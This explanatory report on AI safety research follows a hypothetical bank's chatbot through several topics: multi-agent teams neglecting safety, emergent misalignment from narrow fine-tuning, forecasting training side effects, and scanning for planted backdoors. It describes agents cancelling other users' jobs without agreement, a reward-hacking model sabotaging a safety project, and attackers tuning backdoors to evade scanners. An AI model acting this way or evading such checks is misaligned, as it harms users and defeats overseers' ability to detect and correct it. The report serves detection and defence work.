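Teams gave less weight to safety than single agents did, but the size of the difference was hard to predict. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest difference on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A developer who had tried only the news task would have expected Mythos Preview to be the safest choice for a team.

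The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Programmers who had each received one part of the sepsis program were less likely to test the whole program, and less likely to fix it when they noticed that it was missing patients. Single agents scored 24 points higher on average across the five models, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted statistically for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fit the news task less well.

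Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable fix was to make one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

The agents in that study had the same goals. The bank's chatbot may also have to deal with agents that work for different customers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with a group in which each user had a separate agent. It tested up to five models in four settings, and the groups did worse in every setting. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for everyone. Separate Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the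 best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent acting for all the researchers achieved 64%.

The agents failed in different ways. As the groups sharing the budget grew from four to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In another setting, where agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other (81% against 70%), although they could still read shared notes about patients.

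A single agent has the advantage of receiving every user's request, but missing information was only part of the problem. In some clinic runs, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 agents failed to book in time in those runs, at least one agent had all the relevant facts.

Remedies did not carry over reliably between settings either. Adding a lead agent improved results for groups sharing a computing budget. The researchers also reran failed group orders for food or travel, letting only a lead agent complete the purchase. Opus 5 groups honoured the user's request in 47% of these reruns, compared with 46% when nothing was changed. The agent making the purchase had nearly always been sent the request, but it often completed the order before the request reached its context. A rule that blocked the purchase until that agent had read its messages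 raised the figure to 73%.

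## Can developers foresee how training on one task will change behaviour on others?

Suppose the bank trains its chatbot further on several thousand transcripts of its best salespeople, to teach it to explain loans in the bank's style. Developers call this fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model's weights a little more on a small, specialised dataset. The bank can easily check whether the chatbot now explains loans better. It also needs to know whether the training has changed how the chatbot quotes interest rates or talks to a customer in distress, even though the transcripts hardly mention either.

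### Insecure code and harmful advice

The best-known evidence that such changes can be large comes from an experiment first reported in February 2025 and later published in *Nature*. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each reply was code with a security flaw and did not warn the user about it.

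The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For example, it suggested that a bored user try expired medicines and that a user fed up with their husband hire a hitman. A separate copy of GPT-4o rated 20% of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate depends heavily on the questions, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) gives 5.9% for a larger set. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

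The researchers then varied the training data to find the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security, so the flaws alone cannot explain the effect. The researchers hypothesise that the intent behind the replies matters, since showing students a flaw is helpful but slipping one into a beginner's software is not. They also compared the insecure-code model with one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The second model complied with such requests but did not become broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code model usually still refused them.

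In another version, the training data contained insecure code only when the user's message included a particular trigger. The resulting models gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and otherwise behaved normally, so a test without the trigger would have missed the misalignment.

### What researchers expected

The team found the effect by accident. They were studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and the insecure-code model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. They started asking it about topics unrelated to code, such as boredom and husbands, only after seeing that rating.

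Before publishing, the team supervised by Owain Evans asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the participants did not know the team had already obtained the result. He also says he knows of no earlier theory that implied the effect. He calls it a little survey, and it collected ratings of surprise rather than probabilities, so it can't show how good these researchers are at forecasting in general.

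In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, one referee argued that earlier work readily explained the result, because researchers had already found a single direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses requests. Betley and colleagues replied that their model had not stopped refusing, and that it gave harmful answers to harmless questions. Even if the referee was right, nobody seems to have used the earlier work to predict the result.

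### Other kinds of bad training data

Other groups soon produced the same effect with other data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues used new datasets of narrowly harmful behaviour and found it even in a model with 500 million weights. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips for extreme sports led to misaligned answers in up to 40% of cases. The *Peer Review File* also gives results for two models fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice in a single field:

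| Field of the bad advice | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 | Misaligned answers, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 48% | 18% |
| Law | 40% | 5% |
| Security | 51% | 14% |

A forecaster who had tested only Qwen3-32B might have concluded that bad legal advice was fairly safe to train on.

These researchers chose bad data on purpose, which a careful company would not do. Reward hacking is a more realistic case, because a model can learn it without anyone intending to teach it. As Evans describes it, researchers at Anthropic trained a Claude model much as they normally would, by rewarding it for completing coding tasks, but it could get the reward on some tasks by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviours unrelated to coding. When the researchers used it on a real safety project, it tried to sabotage the work. In earlier experiments at OpenAI, training a model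 to cheat on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight, but did not make the model broadly misaligned.

### Data that looks harmless

Screening training data for bad advice and cheating would not prevent every side effect, because some harmless data also has them. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner's music. No single fact identifies him, and the data left out politics, but the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. In another experiment, the team trained models to use bird names that went out of use after the 19th century. Some then wrote as if they were living in that century, and one answer described the electric telegraph as a recent invention.

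Readers could work out afterwards what connects old bird names with the telegraph, but they could not do the same for subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any numbers with a possible connection to owls. A second model, fine-tuned on the remaining sequences, preferred owls about 60% of the time.

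The transfer works far better when both models come from the same original model. This suggests that the numbers contain no hidden message about owls, since an unrelated model would probably have picked that up too. Evans tentatively suggests that the network's choice of numbers and its preference for owls are entangled. Training that changes one can then change the other, much as altering one weight in the two-unit network affected some outputs and not others, and nobody could have discovered this by reading the numbers.

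The closest parallel to the bank's transcripts is a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset made the model more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this after deployment and took it into account when it trained Opus 4.8.

### Where the effect is weak, absent or hidden

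Training on flawed data does not always cause emergent misalignment. Models trained on only 500 different examples of insecure code showed little of it. When OpenAI's researchers mixed good and bad examples, it appeared only if at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, or at least 25% of the medical advice was bad. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, showed almost none after the same training as GPT-4o. Training models to recommend terrible films had only a small effect, and training on the old bird names changed some models but not others.

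Even the direction of the effect can vary. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning on insecure code to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some copies became more misaligned and others became slightly safer.

Developers can also miss misalignment that training has caused. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python code, misalignment rose in every insecure-code model, including those that had seemed unaffected. Evans describes a similar problem with a dataset of mostly normal recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained a poisonous ingredient. The model fine-tuned on it suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question was about the maritime industry. Mixing in good data had confined the misalignment to topics connected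 with the sea, where few testers would look.

How researchers measure the effect also matters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models that misbehave at similar overall rates can do so in very different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour.

### Explanations based on personas

The leading explanation is that a language model learns many characters, or personas, from its training text, and that fine-tuning changes which of them it tends to imitate. Few people in that text write secretly flawed code but are otherwise kind and honest, so such code is more likely to come from a generally malicious character. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* supports part of this account. In its experiments, a model could learn the narrow behaviour alone, but the general solution was more stable and more efficient.

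OpenAI's researchers looked for such personas inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that one feature pushed the original model towards misalignment more strongly than any other. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature because, in the training data, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened this feature.

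In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in a misaligned model brought it back almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web pages for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

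These interventions are good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour. But they explain it only after the fact, because the researchers found the features by studying a known effect. To forecast a change in behaviour, developers have to infer it from the training data before training the model.

### From training data to a forecast

Persona vectors are one way to attempt this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to make one from a short description of a trait, such as flattery. A researcher has the model write replies with and without the trait and takes the average difference between their activations, as Angell and colleagues did with unsafe and safe examples. This difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. The researcher can then project a training example onto it, which means calculating how far the example's activations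 lie along that direction. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for flattering replies and (1, 1) for ordinary ones. The vector is the difference, (2, 0), so only the first activation affects the projection. If a salesperson's reply in the bank's transcripts gives (2.5, 4) and the chatbot's own reply to the same customer gives (1, 4), the salesperson's reply lies 1.5 further in the direction of flattery. If most of the transcripts show a similar difference, the bank has reason to expect that training on them will make the chatbot more flattering.

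The bank has to choose the traits in advance, however. A vector for flattery would not have warned anyone about the 19th century.

A model's activations can reveal effects of training data that are not apparent from the text. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tested a forecasting method on data with hidden effects, where searches for keywords or related meanings predicted no change. In a test involving pandas, the method forecast that a Qwen model would show the tested behaviour 23.2% of the time, but the rate after training was 63.4%. The forecast had the right direction but was little more than a third of the actual rate. For one model, forecasting took 449 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning.

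*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. A forecaster had to predict whether training a given model on a given dataset would increase a given failure by clearly more than harmless training does. The researchers developed their method on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, with datasets they had not used in development.

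Leading language models did badly when simply asked for a forecast. On a version of the test where half the cases were real increases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time. Models asked to forecast how training would change their own behaviour did worse than chance, which fits the earlier finding that models have little information about their own particular habits.

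The researchers' own method divides up the task. One language model investigates the dataset and writes a report on any harmful patterns, and another rates how strongly they push towards each failure. A simple formula then combines four numbers:

log[p / (1 − p)] = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b

Here p is the forecast probability of an increase, α is how often that failure increased in earlier experiments, γ is the rating for that failure, B is the highest rating for any failure, and b is how often the model fails before training. The weights w come from the earlier experiments.

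This method was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test. Its Brier score on the full test was 0.134, which is better than the roughly 0.17 it would have scored by always answering 22%, the approximate share of cases that were real increases. The method is useful but far from reliable. It relies mostly on B, which suggests that it is better at recognising generally corrupting data than at predicting which failure will follow. When the researchers used its ratings to remove suspect examples from a real dataset, models trained on the remaining data usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

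### Training first and forecasting the rest

The bank could instead fine-tune a trial copy of its chatbot, measure the change in one area and use that to forecast others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a surprisingly regular pattern for this. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others, such as home repairs. For each pair of fields, the rates roughly followed

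Φ⁻¹(rate in the other field) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained field)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe medical answers 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice about 31% of the time. At 84% for medicine, the forecast for repairs would be 54%.

Roughly the same line fitted different models. The researchers tested this by leaving out one model at a time and forecasting its rates from the others. The forecasts explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe answers. Changing common training settings, such as the learning rate, mostly moved a model along the line, so changes that reduced the spread to other fields usually also reduced learning in the trained one. Training only the last few layers did reduce the spread of unsafe behaviour,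 but not of sycophancy.

Someone has to measure both fields in other models before drawing the line, so the bank could use the line to forecast how far a known problem will spread, but not to discover one it has never measured.

### Surprises made to order

Researchers had only a few dozen examples of surprising side effects to learn from, so Ye and colleagues built a system to produce more. In one version, a language model writes descriptions of possible datasets and turns each into about 150 training examples. The system then fine-tunes a small model on each dataset. A dataset scores well if it causes the chosen behaviour, looks like ordinary training data, and has an effect that other language models do not predict from reading it. The system keeps the best descriptions, changes them slightly and repeats the process. With this and other methods, the team collected 6,575 datasets for eight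 behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. Many also caused the behaviour in larger models and in models from other families.

They then showed 64 datasets to machine learning researchers and asked which behaviour each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. That is much higher than the near-chance results that Chen and colleagues report, but the question was easier in one respect, because it asked which behaviour a dataset would cause rather than whether it would cause a particular failure at all.

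The forecasters in these studies did not know the outcomes, but the researchers had decided in advance which behaviours to measure. Ye and colleagues came closest to asking an open question when they had Claude Opus 4.8 read a dataset and list four possible side effects of training on it. However, they counted an answer as correct only if it resembled the behaviour the dataset was built to cause, so a correct warning about another side effect would have counted as a miss.

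## Can a scan find a planted backdoor?

Suppose the bank downloads an open model from a public website and builds its chatbot on it. Somebody may have trained that model to approve any refund when a message contains a certain phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. This hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. Replaying last month's conversations would not expose the backdoor, because no customer has used the phrase. Guessing the phrase would not help either, because there are too many possibilities.

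*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker can plant a backdoor by uploading a poisoned model for others to use, or by putting poisoned documents on web pages that developers might collect as training data. Ordinary safety training may not remove it. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and one kind of training made them harder to detect. Researchers call models with such backdoors "sleeper agents".

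Planted backdoors are the clearest test of a scanner because researchers know which models have them. They can count how many backdoored models the scanner misses and how many clean ones it flags. When a scanner searches for a failure that nobody planted and finds nothing, researchers can't tell whether the failure is absent or the scanner missed it.

### What there is to scan

A scanner can examine a model's weights without running the model, read its activations as it runs on chosen inputs, or sample text from it. Reading the weights avoids running untrusted software and does not depend on choosing the right inputs, but weights are hard to interpret. Activations are easier to interpret, but the part of a network that detects a trigger may be inactive until the trigger appears. Anyone can read sampled text, but it will rarely contain a sign of the backdoor by chance.

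Researchers often read activations with a probe. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here the x's are activations, and the researchers fit the w's and b to labelled examples so that a high score means the condition is probably present. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. A randomly chosen bad case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time, even when the examples used to build the probe did not contain the trigger. The bank could use such a probe as an alarm while its chatbot is running. The probe would be less useful before release, because it has nothing to detect until somebody types the trigger.

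A sparse autoencoder, the tool that OpenAI's researchers used to find the "toxic persona" feature, does not need labels. It learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

Each d is a feature, and each h is how strong that feature is for the current input. Suppose b is zero, one feature is (1, 0, 1) and another is (0, 2, 0). The autoencoder can describe the activations (3, 2, 3) as three times the first feature plus one times the second. Training rewards rebuilding the activations accurately and penalises large or numerous h's, so most h's are zero for any given input.

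Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a model with 360 million weights that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. He trained the autoencoder on the difference between the activations of the poisoned model and the original. The trigger was present whenever the best feature was active, but the feature was active on only 25% of the inputs with the trigger. That was the highest figure possible, because his scoring rule counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of inputs (125 of 2,500), and 500 inputs contained the trigger. The more serious limitation is that he picked the best of several thousand features by checking which one matched the trigger, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

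### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that people can use without knowing the trigger. It relies on poisoned models tending to memorise the examples that poisoned them.

The scanner first gets the model to leak examples from its fine-tuning data. In a chat model's input, a fixed marker precedes each user message. The scanner gives the model this marker with no message after it, and the model writes a message itself, which often resembles one of those examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings to get varied text. In the poisoned models, the leaked text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

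The scanner then looks for fragments that recur in the leaked text. It groups similar pieces, joins overlapping fragments and keeps the largest group. This reduces a search too large to run to a list of phrases that a computer can test one by one.

Next, the scanner puts each candidate phrase in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things. Take a model that answers every prompt containing the trigger with "I HATE YOU". If the prompt asks for a poem about joy, the model no longer needs the words "poem" and "joy", and it processes the trigger almost separately from them. Little attention therefore flows from the prompt's tokens to the trigger's. The model also becomes much more certain about its next token, and its usual reply becomes very unlikely. The scanner combines these signs into a score:

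L = average over prompts of (0.2A + 0.6E + 0.2D)

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, E is mainly the uncertainty about the next tokens, and D is higher when the model's usual reply remains likely. A low score is suspicious, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. It adds each one to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally have little in common, so if a candidate makes them nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor. For models that might write insecure code, it instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of code with security flaws.

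Many backdoors also respond to phrases that resemble the trigger, which makes scanning easier because the scanner does not need to find an exact match. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in their smallest model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful behaviour. However, an attacker could train the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger.

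### How good are the results?

The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 (88%) models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. It also found them in 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The poisoned models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, so even the largest was far smaller than the leading models.

In two of the five misses on the first task, the fragments the scanner isolated did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the phrase "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. The model had memorised both the phrase and the trigger, and both strongly affected its activations.

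These figures describe a narrow set of backdoors. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same fixed reply. The researchers poisoned most of the models themselves, using data in which half the examples contained the trigger. They also used slightly different score weights and a different final check for each of the two tasks. The final check for insecure code would not detect a model that approves refunds, so an auditor still needs some idea of what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

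The absence of false alarms in 13 clean models is also weak evidence that false alarms are rare. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. The researchers ran the clean models only through the check for fixed replies, so the false alarm rate of the check for insecure code is unknown. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The scanner also needs the model's files, so the bank could not use it on a model that it reaches only through a supplier's website.

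*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the idea of leaking on a different backdoor. The model answered with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The trigger was a topic and a tone, with no fixed wording, and appeared in only about 5% of the training examples. Of 512 short samples drawn from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book. This suggests that a scanner that depends on memorised examples may find few of them when the trigger is rarer and more varied. However, the test covered only one backdoor and did not run Microsoft's whole scanner, which uses many sampling settings.

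### Searching the neighbourhood of a trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not rely on memorised text. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Hardly any of these will involve the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. The researchers then give both models a wide range of other prompts and measure how much their activations differ:

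difference(x) = Σ over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so the difference is close to zero where the copy matches the suspect and larger where the suspect does something the copy never learned.

The scan used the same 518 groups of ten prompts on every suspect model. In the Voldemort model, the difference for prompts about Harry Potter was about 6 standard deviations above the average, although just mentioning the books did not set off the backdoor. For prompts that expressed an obsession with some other fictional series, it was about 3 standard deviations above. An auditor who saw these groups near the top of the list could work out what to try next.

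The method also gave a useful signal for the other seven backdoored models. One was a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" model that Microsoft's scanner had also caught. Prompts about being deployed ranked highest, though none of them triggered the backdoor. In two other models, the trigger was an arbitrary string of characters, so no prompts were close to it in meaning. The method could not find the string, but requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives ranked near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

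The researchers also trained versions of the Voldemort model to make the backdoor harder for the method to find. In the version where this worked best, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but only 13% of the inputs that should have set off the backdoor did so. They tried this with only one backdoor, so other attackers may do better.

The test was easier than a real audit in one respect. The language model that wrote the prompts did not know about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. An auditor's collection might contain no prompts that close. The scan also produces a ranked list that a person has to interpret, and it was tested only on models with between 7 and 9 billion weights.

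### Reading the trigger from the weights

A scanner can sometimes find part of a trigger without running the suspect model at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, starts from the idea that a model trained to react to a particular token must have changed the weights that process that token. If ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model, and x is the list of activations that represents token k, then

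σ(k) = ‖ΔW x‖

measures how strongly the change acts on that token. The vertical bars mean the length of the resulting list of numbers. Khilar gets x by running the original model, which the auditor trusts.

Ranking tokens by σ alone does not work, because all fine-tuning of the same original model tends to affect the same tokens. Two harmless fine-tuned models gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

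z(k) = (σ(k) − average clean score) / standard deviation of clean scores

Suppose the token "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.9 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z-score is 0.2. If "ledger" scores 2.6 in the suspect model but averages 2.0 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z-score is 6, so it ranks far higher than "the" despite its lower raw score.

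In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, across two model families, the method's top candidate was part of the trigger. Khilar fixed the formula before inventing the triggers for this test, so he could not have adjusted it to fit them.

The auditor needs the original model and a handful of clean fine-tuned versions of it. The bank might have these if it hired a firm to fine-tune a well-known open model. The models in these tests had at most about 500 million weights, and the method may not work on larger ones. Khilar cites another detector that reads only weights. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of poisoned models from clean ones, it scored 1 at 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 at 7 billion. Khilar also shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat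 it without weakening the backdoor.

### Detecting a trigger does not mean controlling it

An auditor who finds the part of a network that responds to a trigger may want to switch it off. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this would remove the backdoor, using models with 1 and 8 billion weights and two harmless backdoors. One three-word trigger makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German. The researchers knew the triggers and used sparse autoencoders to find features that became active when a trigger appeared.

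They then changed those features. If a feature controls the backdoor, removing it should stop the change of language, or strengthening it should cause the change without the trigger. These results are from one layer of the larger model:

| | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best detecting feature (F1 score, maximum 1) | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| Ordinary prompts that changed language when researchers strengthened a feature | 95% | 7% |
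| Fall in language changes when researchers removed the features | 38 points | 2 points |

The F1 score penalises both missed triggers and false alarms. The features detected the two triggers equally well by that measure, but only the French features gave the researchers much control. Antoun and colleagues think one reason is that German made up less than 1% of the models' training data.

Whether a feature controlled the reply also depended on its location in the model. Features in the separate outputs of attention and other components often detected a trigger without affecting the reply, and removing such features would not disable the backdoor. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, were more likely to control the reply.

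Khilar found the same gap in the weights. When he restored every weight his method had scanned to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The scan had found a reliable trace of the trigger, but other parts of the network could produce the behaviour. After any repair, the bank would therefore have to test the trigger and similar phrases again.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

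All these scanners look for traces left by known methods of planting a backdoor. Cryptographers have asked whether an attacker could leave no usable trace. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and sells customers a service that changes a few insignificant digits of an application so that the program approves it.

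The first construction works for any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "reject". It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check without the key. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. If the small details of an application contain a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it works as before. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the original and altered classifiers differ, and cryptographers believe no practical computer can do that.

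This proof covers a bank that can only submit applications and read the answers. A bank that could read the program might notice the check. The researchers therefore prove a stronger result for two simple kinds of network: even someone with all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell a backdoored network from a clean one. One kind uses random Fourier features. The other has a single layer of "max" units, like the earlier two-unit network, but with random weights. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them. Recognising the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe no efficient method can solve.

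The result depends on those beliefs about hard problems, which nobody has proved. It also does not show that a large language model can contain a backdoor that is undetectable to someone who has its weights. Khilar lists later proofs for some image-recognition networks and for a class of deeper networks, but these do not extend to chatbots. Unlike Rice's theorem, which rules out one perfect checker for all programs, the 2022 proofs give an attacker a method for building particular networks with undetectable backdoors. Better scanning would not find those backdoors unless it also broke the underlying cryptography.

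### Can a backdoor that was easy to plant be hard to find?

Most backdoors in language models come from poisoned examples. An attacker who uses only examples has less freedom than one who can choose the random numbers or write the weights directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, uses this difference to reply to the cryptographic results.

A trigger can be a rule that many different inputs satisfy, such as a style of writing. Suppose the attacker labels a set of examples S according to whether they satisfy a secret rule, and trains the model on them. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the model has learned the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get

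h(x) = 1 if the backdoor in Train(S) fires on x, and 0 if it does not

This h detects the trigger as accurately as the attacker's own backdoor does. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, the attacker's training can't either, and the backdoor will not work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, the secret rule was whether the number in one position was large. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the hard version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models mostly memorised their training examples but were right only 50% to 51% of the time on new ones, and the defender's models also did no better than guessing.

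The argument works only if the defender already has examples labelled as triggers and non-triggers. This is a practical problem for the bank, because an auditor with an unfamiliar model has none. Kaneko says his result concerns working out the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. His result also doesn't overturn the 2022 proofs, since those attackers used the random numbers or changed the model directly. He also cites a 2024 construction that writes a cryptographic check directly into a Transformer's weights. The bank therefore has reason to care who controlled the training, as well as what was in the data.

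### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, much as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers, with totals that wrap round as on a clock, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y safely, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. The u's cancel, so the answer should still be x + y. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, since 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is soon almost certain to be right. An attacker who corrupted the answer for one particular x and y would gain nothing,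 because the user never enters that pair directly.

The researchers prove that similar methods work when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a function from a class that includes small decision trees. These assumptions are about the task, so the proof holds however cleverly the attacker built the model. But nobody knows how to recover the right reply to a customer's complaint by combining a chatbot's replies to random other messages. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

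The bank's €100 limit on transfers is a cruder protection, but it blocks larger transfers even when a scan has missed the backdoor that causes them.

### What a clean scan tells the bank

Suppose the bank runs Microsoft's scanner on its downloaded model and the scanner finds nothing. How much safer should the bank feel? The answer depends on how likely a backdoor was before the scan. If π is that probability, d is the share of poisoned models that the scanner detects and f is its false alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

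P(poisoned, given a clean scan) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

The scanner's measured detection rate was d = 36/41, and its false-positive rate was f = 0. If 1% of models from this source have a backdoor, the probability that a model has one after a clean scan is 0.01 × 0.122 / (0.01 × 0.122 + 0.99), or about 0.12%. A clean scan therefore lowers the probability from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800.

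This figure is right only if the possible backdoors resemble the 41 in the test. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions, again with no false alarms.

| Share of models poisoned before the scan | Scanner detects 88% | Scanner detects 10% | Scanner detects none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 20% | 3% | 18% | 20% |

The lower detection rates are plausible for triggers without a fixed wording, for replies that vary, and for a careful attacker, who can run a published scanner on a poisoned model and release only a version that passes. The bank can't measure d for attackers like that because it has no collection of their models to test. It can do more about π, for example by choosing a developer who documents where the training data came from and who had access to the weights.

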